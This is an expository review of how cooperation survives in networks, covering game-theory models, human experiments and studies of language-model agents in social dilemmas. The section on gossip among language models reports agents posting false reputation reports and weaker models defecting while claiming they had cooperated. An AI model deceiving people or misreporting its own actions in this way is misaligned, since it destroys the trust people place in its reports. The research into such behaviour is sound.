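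This explains why the custom survives when newcomers cannot talk to each other. The explanation is less convincing when they can talk, because two people negotiating a link could agree to start cooperating right away.

Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, assumed that some people are too impatient to care about a lasting link and will always cheat. Patient people can't tell at first which kind of partner they have met, so they begin with a low level of cooperation and raise it once the other has proved reliable. Anyone who leaves a partner has to go through this stage again with the next one. New partners can't skip it by negotiating, because an impatient partner would make the same promises as a patient one.

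Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, compared the poor start of a relationship to a bond that each partner posts by giving up some early gains. She also noted that new partners would like to waive the bond, but that doubt about each other's type can stop them. This seems to me the better answer for people, who can usually talk and usually have doubts.

A few impatient people can even make a fixed probation unnecessary. Suppose δ = 0.9 and seven in ten of the people looking for a partner cheat and move on every time. A patient player who cooperates straight away and leaves anyone who defects can expect 24.3 points from starting a search, because it will probably be cheated a few times before it finds a good partner. Staying loyal to a good partner is worth 30 points. Cheating that partner and searching again is worth 5 points now and 0.9 × 24.3 afterwards, or 26.9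 in all, so the player stays loyal. If everyone looking for a partner were trustworthy, cheating would be worth 32 points, and the player would cheat and leave.

With these payoffs, the arrangement works only if between about 7 and 40 percent of available partners are cooperators. At δ = 3/4 no percentage works, because a patient newcomer does better by defecting in the first round. Partners then need a real probation period.

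Most available partners can be defectors because, as Immorlica and colleagues point out, cooperators settle into lasting links and stop looking, while defectors constantly need new partners. The people looking for partners are therefore less trustworthy than the population they come from.

### Having many partners

A player with several partners has more to lose by defecting. In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, each player can open a fixed number of links and gets more only when others offer them. It makes the same move with all its partners, and they all leave if it defects. A defector therefore has to start again with new partners every round, while a cooperator slowly collects them. With our payoffs, a cooperator with two loyal partners gets 6 points a round, more than a defector gets from one new victim.

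In the model, people never gain by planning to behave well for years, build up a large network, and then cheat everyone in it at once, because the network becomes more valuable as it grows. For some payoffs, though, cooperators may turn to cheating if, by bad luck, few people have offered them links.

Links also have to last for cooperation to hold. Axelrod, Riolo and Cohen, in *Beyond Geography* (2002), simulated 256 agents playing the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent had four neighbours, and each game lasted only four moves. After every period, each agent usually copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. When neighbours were chosen at random but stayed the same for the whole run, agents averaged 2.575 points a move. When neighbours were reshuffled every period, the average fell to 1.098, just above the 1 point that mutual defection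 earns. Fixed neighbours on a grid did no better than fixed random ones, averaging 2.557.

None of these agents could leave a partner. The results therefore show how much lasting links help cooperation. They also suggest that letting people change partners could be harmful, since constant change destroyed cooperation. The harm depends largely on who changes partners and why.

### When ties and strategies change together

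In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) model 1,000 agents with an average of 30 ties each. An agent either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects on all of them, so it can't reciprocate. The agents play a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. More successful strategies spread through the population while agents try to replace partners who defect.

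Everyone is content with a cooperative partner and wants to get away from a defector. When A cooperates and B defects, A wants to move the tie and B wants to keep it. A gets its way with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(A's payoff − B's payoff))),

where β is 0.005. The tie then moves from B to one of B's other neighbours, picked at random. With β so small, the contest is nearly even. A cooperator whose total is 30 points below the defector's still succeeds 46 percent of the time. If both defect, the tie always moves, and the same formula gives the chance that A is the one who keeps it.

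In the model, whether cooperators or defectors win depends on W, the ratio of how quickly agents change their ties to how quickly they change their strategies. At W = 0, ties are fixed and defectors take over. When agents have 30 ties each, cooperators eliminate defectors once W rises above about 4, or roughly four attempts to change a tie for every change of strategy. Below that, agents copy successful defectors before those defectors lose enough partners to stop being successful. The threshold is higher when agents have more ties, because there are more bad ones to replace.

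This is a large effect. Santos and colleagues cite an earlier result that, on a fixed network, a lone cooperator has a chance only if the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) is greater than the average number of ties. With an average of 30 ties, the benefit of helping would have to be more than 30 times the cost, whereas in their simulation it was twice the cost.

Defectors also want cooperative partners. In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008) let the speed at which agents drop bad partners evolve too, which led to an arms race between cooperators and defectors.

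Changing ties does not always produce cooperation everywhere. In the model of Bilancini and Boncinelli (2009), in *The co-evolution of cooperation and defection under local interaction*, an agent receives b from each cooperative partner and pays a single cost l if it cooperates itself. It can have at most m partners and has a chance p of being able to cut each link in each period. Agents look only one period ahead and guess that a quarter of the strangers on offer are cooperators. An agent then cooperates if the number of its cooperative partners is greater than

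l/(pb) + m/4.

Take b = 3, l = 3, m = 8 and p = 1/2. The threshold is 4, so an agent cooperates if at least five of its eight partners do. If agents can cut links only half as often, the threshold rises to 6, and at least seven partners must cooperate. The more cooperating partners an agent has, the more it could lose by defecting. The population may therefore end up all cooperating, all defecting, or split into separate groups of cooperators and defectors.

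A weakness of the model by Santos and colleagues is that nobody can refuse a new tie. If A moves a tie from B to C, C has to accept it even if A is a defector. People can usually turn down a partner they don't trust, and experiments can test whether this makes a difference.

### Experiments with people

When people can't change partners, the shape of their network seems to matter little. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, put 625 people on a grid where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 others on an uneven network where people had between two and 16. Cooperation rates were similar, although theory had predicted more cooperation on the uneven network. People cooperated 36.8 percent of the time on the grid and 40.5 percent on the uneven network, according to the data in Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia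 Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. When the experimenters reshuffled partners every round, the rates fell to 29.2 and 32.2 percent.

Lasting links therefore helped a little, but left people far short of full cooperation. The payoffs were also slightly unusual, because anyone facing a defector got 0 whether they cooperated or defected. Two cooperators got 7 each, and a player who defected on a cooperator got 10.

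Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, likewise found no significant effect of network shape. In their experiments, groups of 24 people contributed to shared projects with their neighbours on five fixed networks, ranging from separate cliques to random connections.

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans*, compared fixed ties with changeable ones in 40 sessions with 785 people, an average of about 20 per network. The experimenters kept ties fixed in some sessions and reshuffled them every round in others. In the rest, players could change ties themselves, either rarely or often. Cooperation declined in every condition except the one where players could change ties often. Rand and colleagues found that these players tended to drop defectors and link to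 cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate. According to The Harvard Crimson (2011), people who had at first refused to cooperate were twice as eager to do so after the others had excluded them.

The program chose at random whom each player could approach or drop, and nobody could turn down a new link. The result is therefore weaker support than it seemed for a threshold of the kind Santos and colleagues had found.

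Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, removed both restrictions. Players could propose a link to anyone, but the other person had to accept it. Either side could end a link without the other's consent. These rules are close to what a negotiated link requires. Each game had 24 players and 12 rounds, with each player starting with five partners. Players saw what everyone had done in up to five previous rounds and made a single move for all their partners. After every round, or every third or sixth round, they could make one, three or five changes to their links.

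The payoffs for each partner were 7, 4, 1 and −1. When players could change partners after every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80 and 100 percent for most of the game, while it declined on fixed networks. Allowing just one partner change every three rounds raised cooperation significantly. Allowing more changes raised it further, but by smaller and smaller amounts, with no sign of a threshold.

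I think this is the most informative of the experiments, though its players were unusually experienced. 108 people took part in 94 games, and each played about 21 times on average. Wang and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics, but newcomers might play differently.

The players rarely punished defectors by leaving them. Only 10 percent of their changes to links were deletions, and cooperators accepted about 40 percent of the proposals they received from defectors. Cooperators protected themselves mostly by not linking to defectors in the first place. Defectors were more than twice as likely to approach other defectors as to approach cooperators.

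The payoffs explain much of this. Adding a cooperative partner brought a cooperator 4 points a round, while dropping a defector saved only 1. A player with a limited number of changes did better to use them to add partners. Defectors had no reason to drop anyone, since they gained points even from each other.

Wang and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that a cooperator lost 5 points to a defector instead of 1, and two defectors lost a point each. Despite the greater risk, in seven of nine games more than 90 percent of players cooperated in at least nine of the 12 rounds. Deletions rose to 22 percent of changes, now that leaving a defector was worth more than finding another cooperator.

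Adding the same number to every payoff doesn't change anyone's incentives when partners are fixed, but it can change them when players can leave, because they also compare each payoff with their outside option. In our table, even a cooperator facing a constant defector gets 0, which is no worse than having no partner. It gains by leaving only if it can find something better, such as another partner or the hired labourer worth 2 points to Hume's farmer.

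### Is it the freedom to leave?

In all these experiments, each player had to make the same move with every partner. Someone with four loyal partners and one cheat could not defect on the cheat without defecting on the other four, so cutting the link was the only way to punish the cheat alone. If changeable ties help because they let players single out a cheat, people on fixed networks should cooperate as much as those on changeable ones when they can make a separate move with each partner.

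Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, found that players on fixed networks who could choose a separate move for each partner cooperated as much as players who could change partners, according to a Northwestern University summary of the study. The experiment had 2,675 participants, so it is strong evidence. The advantage of changeable ties over fixed ones therefore seems to come largely from being able to respond to each partner separately, which two players in an ordinary repeated game can always do.

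Melamed and colleagues also varied how much players knew about others' past behaviour. This information affected whom people chose as partners, but it was the ability to change ties that raised cooperation, with or without the information. So leaving a partner can work as a punishment even when other players don't know how that partner behaved.

Moving away from a bad partner is not enough to sustain cooperation if people can't also choose where they end up. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, had people play on a grid with empty spaces they could move into. The ability to move had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Groups of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, because those at the edges grew tired of being cheated.

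It is also unclear how far such results apply to purely self-interested agents. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, point out two ways changeable ties could help. Selfish players may cooperate to keep good partners, or people who already like to cooperate may find one another and stay together. In Wang and colleagues' games with the original payoffs, cooperation collapsed near the known end to the same low level as on fixed networks. Most players evidently cooperated only while they could still gain from it.

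*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) provides further evidence of calculation. When ties could change, selfish neighbours made people more selfish, but cooperative neighbours did not make them more cooperative. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people were thinking about the partners they hoped to attract. Someone surrounded by defectors can have good reason to start cooperating, so that better partners will want to link to them.

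### Language models on fixed networks

Researchers have begun to repeat these experiments with agents run by large language models. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues took the fixed networks and payoffs from the experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues and replaced the people with models. They tried nine models with openly available weights on the grid. These cooperated at very different rates, and Llama 4 came closest to the people, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. The percentages of cooperative moves were:

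| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed partners | 36.8 | 29.1 |
| Grid, reshuffled partners | 29.2 | 23.8 |
| Uneven network, fixed partners | 40.5 | 31.4 |
| Uneven network, reshuffled partners | 32.2 | 36.1 |

Among the Llama 4 agents, as among people, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the two fixed networks gave similar results. But on the uneven network, the agents cooperated more when their partners kept changing, whereas people cooperated less. The agents' individual cooperation rates also varied far less, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points on the fixed grid, compared with 17 for people.

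The model's resemblance to humans on the grid is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the model for its fit there. They conclude that a group of models can produce totals similar to those of a human group even when the individual agents follow different rules from people. Making a fifth of the agents move at random brought some fluctuations closer to human ones but did not correct the agents' rules.

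*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 with groups of 50 agents, each with a personality type written into its prompt. Most of the work used a small version of Llama 3.2. Cooperation was highest on a regular network and tended to fall as Qiu replaced local ties with random ones. On networks where a few agents had many more ties than the rest, changing those agents' personalities raised cooperation from 28 to 67 percent.

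The prompts probably matter more here than the networks. In separate games between pairs, agents described as "feeling" types cooperated 76 percent of the time and "thinking" types 22 percent, though the payoffs were the same. Because a few words of description made such a large difference, the results are a poor guide to how agents without assigned personalities would behave.

### Language models that can change partners

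In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) let the agents change partners. Eight agents played 16 rounds, starting with a dollar each. In each round, an agent could pay 5 cents per partner to give each of them 10 cents, or keep its money. After each round, the program randomly picked one of an agent's partners or a non-partner, and the agent decided whether to drop the partner or add the non-partner. The agents ran on four small open models: Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi 3.

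In groups where all eight agents used the same model, Mistral always cooperated and Llama 3 cooperated 86 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the starting network. Gemma 3's cooperation rate ranged from 19 to 76 percent and Phi 3's from 32 to 43 percent. Cooperative groups generally gained links as they played, while uncooperative groups such as Gemma 3's lost them. In mixed groups that started with few links, the average number of partners rose from 2.5 to 5.

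We would expect this pattern if agents keep good partners and leave bad ones. But their prompts told them to do roughly that, by deciding whether to keep or add a partner based on its previous action. The links may therefore show only that the models could follow the instruction.

We also can't tell whether the chance to leave made the agents more cooperative, because there were no groups with fixed ties to compare. Mistral's perfect record suggests a fixed habit more than a response to losing partners. Agents told to maximise their own wealth cooperated 89 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent under a neutral prompt and 93 percent when told to maximise everyone's. The selfish instruction may have led them to think about keeping partners, or the wording may have changed their behaviour for some other reason. Fardnia and colleagues don't say how many times they ran each experiment,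 so some of the differences could be chance. The models are also much weaker than the best ones available in 2026, which might be better at judging when to keep a partner and when to cheat and leave.

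## How do reputation and third parties support a link?

So far, a player who cheated and left could start again with a partner who knew nothing about it. If the new partner had heard what happened, it could refuse to cooperate from the start, and the cheat would be punished by a player it had never met.

Theorists call cooperation based on reputation "indirect reciprocity". A helps B because B has helped C, and B helps C partly in the hope that someone like A will hear of it. Indirect reciprocity relies on a group's collective memory, as *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains, whereas a player using tit for tat needs to remember only what its own partner did.

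### Image scoring

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the standard model in 1998. People meet at random, and one of them, the donor, can give up c so that the other, the recipient, gains b. In *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, a person's image score rises by one point each time they help and falls by one each time they refuse. The donor helps only if the recipient's score is positive. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* describes a simpler version with only two scores, good for someone who helped and bad for someone who refused.

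A bad score deters cheating only if other people know about it. Let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, and suppose donors help anyone they don't know to be bad. Suppose too that everyone has one chance to give and one to receive in each round. When everyone helps, each person gets b − c. Someone with a record of cheating gives nothing and receives b only from donors who haven't heard, so they can expect (1 − q)b. Helping pays better if

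b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of donors need to know. A helper gets 2 points a round, while a cheat gets 1.5 if half of the donors know and 2.25 if only a quarter do.

In the 5, 3, 1, 0 table, a cheat gets 5 from a partner who hasn't heard and 1 from a partner who has, or 5 − 4q on average. This is less than 3 if q is above 1/2. Under grim trigger, δ had to reach the same thresholds, c/b and 1/2. Meeting a new partner who knows the cheat's record has the same effect as meeting the old partner again. If the game may also end after any round, a cheat suffers only if there is another round and the next partner has heard, so the condition in the donation game becomes δq ≥ c/b. With δ = 3/4, q must be at least 4/9.

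### Why refusing a cheat looks like cheating

Suppose Bob has cheated someone, and Ann, who knows this, refuses to help him. She is following the rule, but her score falls just as if she had refused someone who deserved help. Cara hears only that Ann refused somebody, so she refuses Ann, and Cara's score falls too. As Roberts (2015) describes in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, people face a dilemma because refusing to help cheats damages their own reputations, while helping cheats undermines cooperation.

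The payoffs make this worse by giving Ann a reason to help Bob even if he is a cheat. Suppose the next person who could help Ann looks only at her last move. If she refuses Bob, she saves 1 point but loses 3 points of help with probability q, so she does better to help him whenever q is above 1/3. People need the same condition to have a reason to help anyone, so when reputation is strong enough to make people help each other, it also makes them help cheats.

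Even if everyone follows the rule against their own interest, mistakes will gradually destroy cooperation. Suppose everyone knows everyone else's last move, and one in a hundred attempts to help fails. A player ends a round with a good record only if they meet someone with a good record and succeed in helping them. The share of players with good records therefore shrinks by 1 percent a round, halves in 69 rounds and eventually reaches zero. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites earlier theoretical work that also concluded that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable when people make such errors.

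### Judging the reason for a refusal

The usual remedy is to consider whom a person refused. Under a rule called standing, Ann loses her good name for refusing someone good but not for refusing someone bad. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, a community's social norm includes both an assessment rule of this kind and a rule for how to act. The table compares image scoring with three assessment rules that consider the recipient's record, all of which appear in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*.

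| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good player | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good player | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad player | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad player | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

With the same 1 percent of mistakes, about 99 percent of players have good records at any time under simple standing or stern judging. Players get a bad record only when they try to help a good player and fail, and they recover in the next round. Under shunning, anyone who meets a bad player gets a bad record whatever they do, so good records disappear as quickly as under image scoring.

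Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that sustain cooperation despite errors and found eight, now known as the leading eight. Under all of them, anyone who helps a good player gets a good record, and anyone who refuses one gets a bad record. A good player who refuses a bad one stays good. The eight differ only in the records they give to a good player who helps a bad one, and to a bad player who helps or refuses another bad one. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning, because those two give a bad record to a good player who refuses a bad one.

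Standing requires much more information than image scoring. To judge Ann under image scoring, Cara needs to know only that Ann refused Bob, but under standing she also needs to know whether Bob was good or bad at the time, which depends on whom Bob had refused, and so on. If everyone agrees on a label for each player, Cara can do without the history, but people who hear different stories will disagree about the labels. If Cara hasn't heard about Bob, she will still take Ann for a cheat.

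Ann is still safer than under image scoring. She loses 3 points of help only if the next donor knows that she refused Bob but doesn't know Bob's record. If donors learn these two facts independently, the chance of this is q(1 − q), which is at most a quarter. Ann's expected loss is then at most 0.75 points, less than the 1 point she saves by refusing. If help is worth more than four times its cost, though, fear of being misjudged can again lead people to help cheats.

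Roberts proposes the simpler solution of letting donors choose whom to help. Ann can ignore Bob and help someone with a good record, so her score doesn't suffer. In his model, image scoring led to cycles of cooperation and defection when pairs were random, but there was almost as much cooperation as possible when donors could choose. Similarly, the people in Wang, Suri and Watts's experiment protected themselves mainly by not linking to defectors.

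### Friends in common

In these models, news about a cheat has to reach strangers. Among people who already know each other, one shared friend may be enough to make favours worth doing. In *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012) studied people who need each other's help too rarely for any pair to keep exchanging favours without outside support.

Suppose the giver of a favour loses 1 point and the receiver gains 3, each of two friends needs a favour with probability 0.05 in any round, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Each friend expects to gain 0.05 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.1 points a round from the link. All future rounds together are worth δ/(1 − δ) = 9 times as much, or 0.9 points. A friend who is asked for a favour now would have to give up 1 point to keep a link worth 0.9, and so refuses. Two people on their own therefore exchange no favours, although both would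 gain if they did.

If refusing a favour would end two such links, the friend would lose 1.8 points in future favours and save only 1, so the friend would do the favour. A refusal can end two links when Ann, Bob and Cara are all friends with one another. Suppose Ann refuses Bob and he ends their link. Ann's remaining link, with Cara, is worth 0.9, which is less than the 1 point she saves by refusing a favour, so she will refuse the next time Cara asks. Cara can foresee this, so she stops helping Ann even if she isn't angry on Bob's behalf.

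Bob and Cara's link then fails for the same reason. Each of the three would lose 1.8 points by refusing a favour, so their agreement to help one another is self-enforcing.

If Ann had four friends who didn't know each other, she would lose only her link with Bob by refusing him, so having many friends is not enough to support a link. *A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures* (2017) distinguishes the power of a go-between from what it calls favour capital, the number of a person's friends who share another friend with them. Someone whose friends don't know each other may be a powerful go-between but has little favour capital.

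Ann would also lose two links if the friends formed a larger ring, in which each person exchanges favours with the two on either side. But in a ring of ten, a single refusal would eventually break every link, including those of six people who had no link with either person in the quarrel. Jackson and colleagues looked for networks in which the damage stays local, and found that every link in them must be "supported", meaning the two people it joins have a friend in common.

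When everyone's situation is alike, these networks are what Jackson and colleagues call social quilts. A social quilt is made up of small groups whose members are all linked to each other, and the groups are joined like the branches of a tree. Suppose Ann belongs to one triangle with Bob and Cara and another with Dan and Eve. If she refuses Bob, the first triangle collapses and she loses 1.8 points, but the second survives. *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (2023) argues that people in such a network should also be less inclined to cut links, because other people's quarrels are less likely to reach them.

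These groups have to be larger when favours are rarer. If each person needs a favour with probability 0.02 a round, a link is worth 0.36. Three links are worth 1.08, just enough to justify a favour, so favours are possible only in groups of at least four.

Someone with few connections can do less harm than others by reporting a refusal, but these calculations treat everyone as equally able to punish one. *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement* argues that this weaker threat makes a well-connected person more tempted to refuse them a favour. The less connected person expects this and becomes less willing to help in return.

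### Favours in Indian villages

Jackson and colleagues tested their theory on networks of favours in 75 villages in rural India and found high levels of support. Support differs from clustering, which is the share of pairs among a person's friends who are friends with each other. In Ann's two triangles, all four of her links are supported, but only two of the six possible pairs among her friends are linked, so her clustering is 1/3. If she belonged to five triangles, it would be 1/9. According to *The Local Approach to Causal Inference under Network Interference* (2021), Jackson and colleagues took the combination of high support and low clustering in real networks as evidence for their model.

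*A Network Formation Model Based on Subgraphs* (2016) reports a further test comparing exchanges of favours with exchanges of advice in 75 Indian villages. If people need shared friends to enforce favours, triangles should be more common among favour links than among advice links, after allowing for how common each kind of link is. The results were consistent with this.

This comparison makes the evidence much stronger. Relatives and close neighbours often have friends in common whether or not anyone enforces favours, so high support alone proves little. But villagers might turn to relatives more for favours than for advice, which would produce the same difference. The networks also don't show whether people who refused a favour lost their other friends.

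### Gossip among language models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gossip could sustain cooperation among language-model agents instructed to pursue only their own payoffs. Nine agents played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. In each round, two of them met and one decided whether to help the other. No pair met twice, so no agent could directly repay or punish a partner.

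After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The other agents saw the message but not the donor's move. In one version, the researchers told the agents that the game would go on indefinitely, with δ = 0.99, but stopped it after 36 rounds. In another, the agents knew which round would be the last. Each agent decided whether to help only four times per game, and the researchers ran every version five times with each of eight models.

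Without gossip, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. With gossip and no known last round, cooperation can also be an equilibrium if δ is at least c/b, or 0.2. With a known last round, the agents should defect even if they can gossip. The percentages of decisions to help were:

| Model | No known end, no gossip | No known end, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
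| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |

When the game had no known end, gossip greatly increased cooperation in every model. The last four, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, followed the theory closely. They defected when there was no gossip, and almost always defected when they knew which round would be the last. GPT-4o mini hardly responded to incentives. It helped every time even when δ was only 0.1, too low for cooperation to be worthwhile, while DeepSeek in reasoning mode never helped at that value.

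The results varied between games. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 0 and −1 and no known end, DeepSeek in reasoning mode still cooperated every time with gossip, but Llama 4 Maverick did so only 17 percent of the time. In a game where agents could invest in one another, Kimi-K2 agents invested nothing with or without gossip. In a simulated market, buyers' reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 percent when DeepSeek in reasoning mode ran the agents, but only from 0 to 13 percent when GPT-4o mini did.

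The experiment is good evidence that many models can use reputation when someone points it out, but weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted. In the gossip version, the instructions warned donors that a permanent message about them might affect how others treated them, and suggested using earlier messages to judge whether a partner was trustworthy. In the version without gossip, the instructions said that nobody else would find out what donors did. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may need less prompting.

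The wording of messages mattered too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed what the numbers meant, and several models did worse even then. In a sentence, an agent can explain that a donor refused someone because that person was a cheat, which a community needs to know to apply standing.

### False reports

Agents sometimes posted false messages even when they had nothing obvious to gain. A Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had defected. A Qwen agent condemned another donor as a defector, although that donor had helped, and advised everyone to refuse him.

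Reputation can support cooperation even when some reports are false. Suppose a fraction e of reports are false, each donor hears a given report with probability q, and donors refuse anyone they have heard is bad. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a helper can then expect 2(1 − qe) points a round and a cheat 3(1 − q(1 − e)). If everyone hears every report (q = 1), helping earns more than cheating as long as fewer than 40 percent of reports are false. If each donor has only a 50 percent chance of hearing (q = 0.5), the limit falls to 20 percent.

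People also need a reason to report honestly. Zhu and colleagues prove that honest gossip can be part of an equilibrium, but in their proof the recipient's payoff doesn't depend on what it writes. This honesty is fragile, because an agent that profited even slightly from ruining a rival's reputation or selling praise would lie.

To test for this, Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars. The ordinary agents could compare the reports with their own experience, and a falsely accused agent knew its accuser was lying. In another test, a single agent always defected and posted no messages. The others helped it less and less as it met more of them, though it could still exploit its early partners.

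Zhu and colleagues also let donors report on themselves. The stronger reasoning models stayed cooperative and honest, while weaker ones sometimes defected but claimed to have cooperated, which reduced their own earnings in the long run.

Friends in a triangle have a better reason to be honest than someone who sends a public message, who loses nothing by sending it. If Bob falsely claims that Ann refused him and ends their link, the triangle collapses and he loses 1.8 points in future favours.

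### New names and newcomers

A bad reputation punishes a cheat only if it stays with them. Immorlica and colleagues pointed out that online, a cheat can return under a new name. If people help strangers by default, a cheat who changes names after every round gets 3 points a round in the donation game, compared with 2 for an honest player, no matter how widely people share records. The cheats in Zhu and colleagues' experiments kept their names, so the results don't address this problem.

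One answer is to make newcomers help someone once, and receive no help themselves in that round, before others treat them as good. A cheat then gains 1 point today but gets −1 instead of 2 in the next round. Honesty is the better choice if 3δ ≥ 1, so δ needs to be only 1/3. One round of this probation is enough because newcomers have to give help as well as go without it. Honest newcomers also have to go through it, so at δ = 3/4 each can expect 5 points in total, compared with 8 for an established member.

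Charging for names costs honest people less than it costs cheats. A cheat gains 1 point per name and has to buy another a round later, so a fee of 1/δ, or 1.33 points at δ = 3/4, removes the profit. An honest newcomer pays the fee once and can expect 6.67 points. The fee also makes it expensive for one person to invent several witnesses who praise each other, but it keeps out anyone who can't afford it.

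If everyone could have only one permanent name, honest newcomers would lose nothing and could expect the full 8 points. But somebody would have to check people's identities, and a person whose reputation was ruined by a false report could never start again.

Newcomers face a different obstacle in networks of favours. Suppose Dan wants to join Ann, Bob and Cara. If he links only to Ann, their link is worth 0.9 and fails, as it would between any two people on their own. If he links to both Ann and Bob, he weakens the original triangle. Ann would still have a working triangle with Bob and Dan if she refused Cara, so refusing would save her 1 point and lose her only 0.9. The three friends therefore have good reason to keep Dan out, even if they are sure he is honest. Ann could safely take on Dan and Eve together if Dan and Eve also exchanged favours with each other, because the three of them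 would form a separate triangle.

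## Which links will agents agree to form and keep?

Dan wanted to join Ann, Bob and Cara, but they had good reason to turn him away. Both sides must agree to start a link, because each will have to give something up for the other and neither can force the other to do so. Either side can end the link alone. Once Ann stops doing favours for Bob, their link is over, even if Bob wants to keep it.

Jackson (2001), in *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks*, gives marriage, friendship, alliances and trade as examples of relationships that need both sides' consent. Advertising and links between web pages are exceptions, since one side can create them alone.

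### Pairwise stability

The game theorist Roger Myerson began this line of work in 1977 by studying networks whose links were already in place. The links showed who could talk to whom, and only people connected by them could earn money together. Myerson worked out how they would share the money if both sides of every link gained equally from the link. In 1988 he and Robert Aumann let the players choose their own links. In their model, a link forms only if both players signal that they want it, according to *Building social networks under consent* (Gilles, 2019).

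In these early models, three people joined by two links earned as much in total as three people joined by three links. Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, let the total depend on the exact pattern of links, so they could include what links cost. They call a network pairwise stable if no agent gains by cutting a link and no unlinked pair would agree to add one.

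To state this exactly, let uᵢ(g) be what agent i gets from network g, and let g − ij and g + ij be the same network without and with the link between i and j. The network g is pairwise stable if:

- for every link ij in g, uᵢ(g) ≥ uᵢ(g − ij) and uⱼ(g) ≥ uⱼ(g − ij);
- for every link ij missing from g, if uᵢ(g + ij) > uᵢ(g), then uⱼ(g + ij) < uⱼ(g).

The second condition means that a link forms if one agent gains and the other is merely indifferent.

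If a link needs offers from both people, making no offers is always a Nash equilibrium, because no one can create a link alone. Nash equilibrium therefore allows two people to stay unlinked even when both would gain from a link. Pairwise stability rules this out by letting the two of them form the link together.

### Three agents and the cost of a link

Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model describes people who value contact with each other, including contact through friends. Suppose a direct contact is worth a = 0.5 to each side, and a contact through one other person is worth a² = 0.25. Each end of a link costs k. With three agents, there are four possible patterns:

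| Network | Payoffs | Total | k = 0.2 | k = 0.3 | k = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One link | 0.5 − k for each linked agent | 1 − 2k | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Star (two links) | Centre 1 − 2k, ends 0.75 − k each | 2.5 − 4k | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Triangle | 1 − 2k each | 3 − 6k | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

In a star, one agent is linked to all the others, who have no links to each other. If two of those others formed a link, each would gain 0.25 by turning an indirect contact into a direct one, but lose k. When k is below 0.25, they will form the link, so everyone ends up linked to everyone else, which also gives the largest total payoff.

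When k is between 0.25 and 0.625, the star gives the largest total. It is also pairwise stable if k is below 0.5, because each link then brings the centre more than k.

When k is above 0.5, the centre loses on every link. At k = 0.55, each end gets 0.2, but the centre gets −0.1. Cutting one link reduces its loss to 0.05, and cutting both brings it back to 0. The ends would like to keep their links but can't. Only the empty network is stable, although the star would give the three agents 0.3 in total.

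The star fails because the centre bears the burden of connecting the ends and gets nothing for it. In larger groups, the same problem can produce too many links. When k is above 0.5, nobody will keep a partner who brings no other contacts, so in a stable network everyone with any links has at least two.

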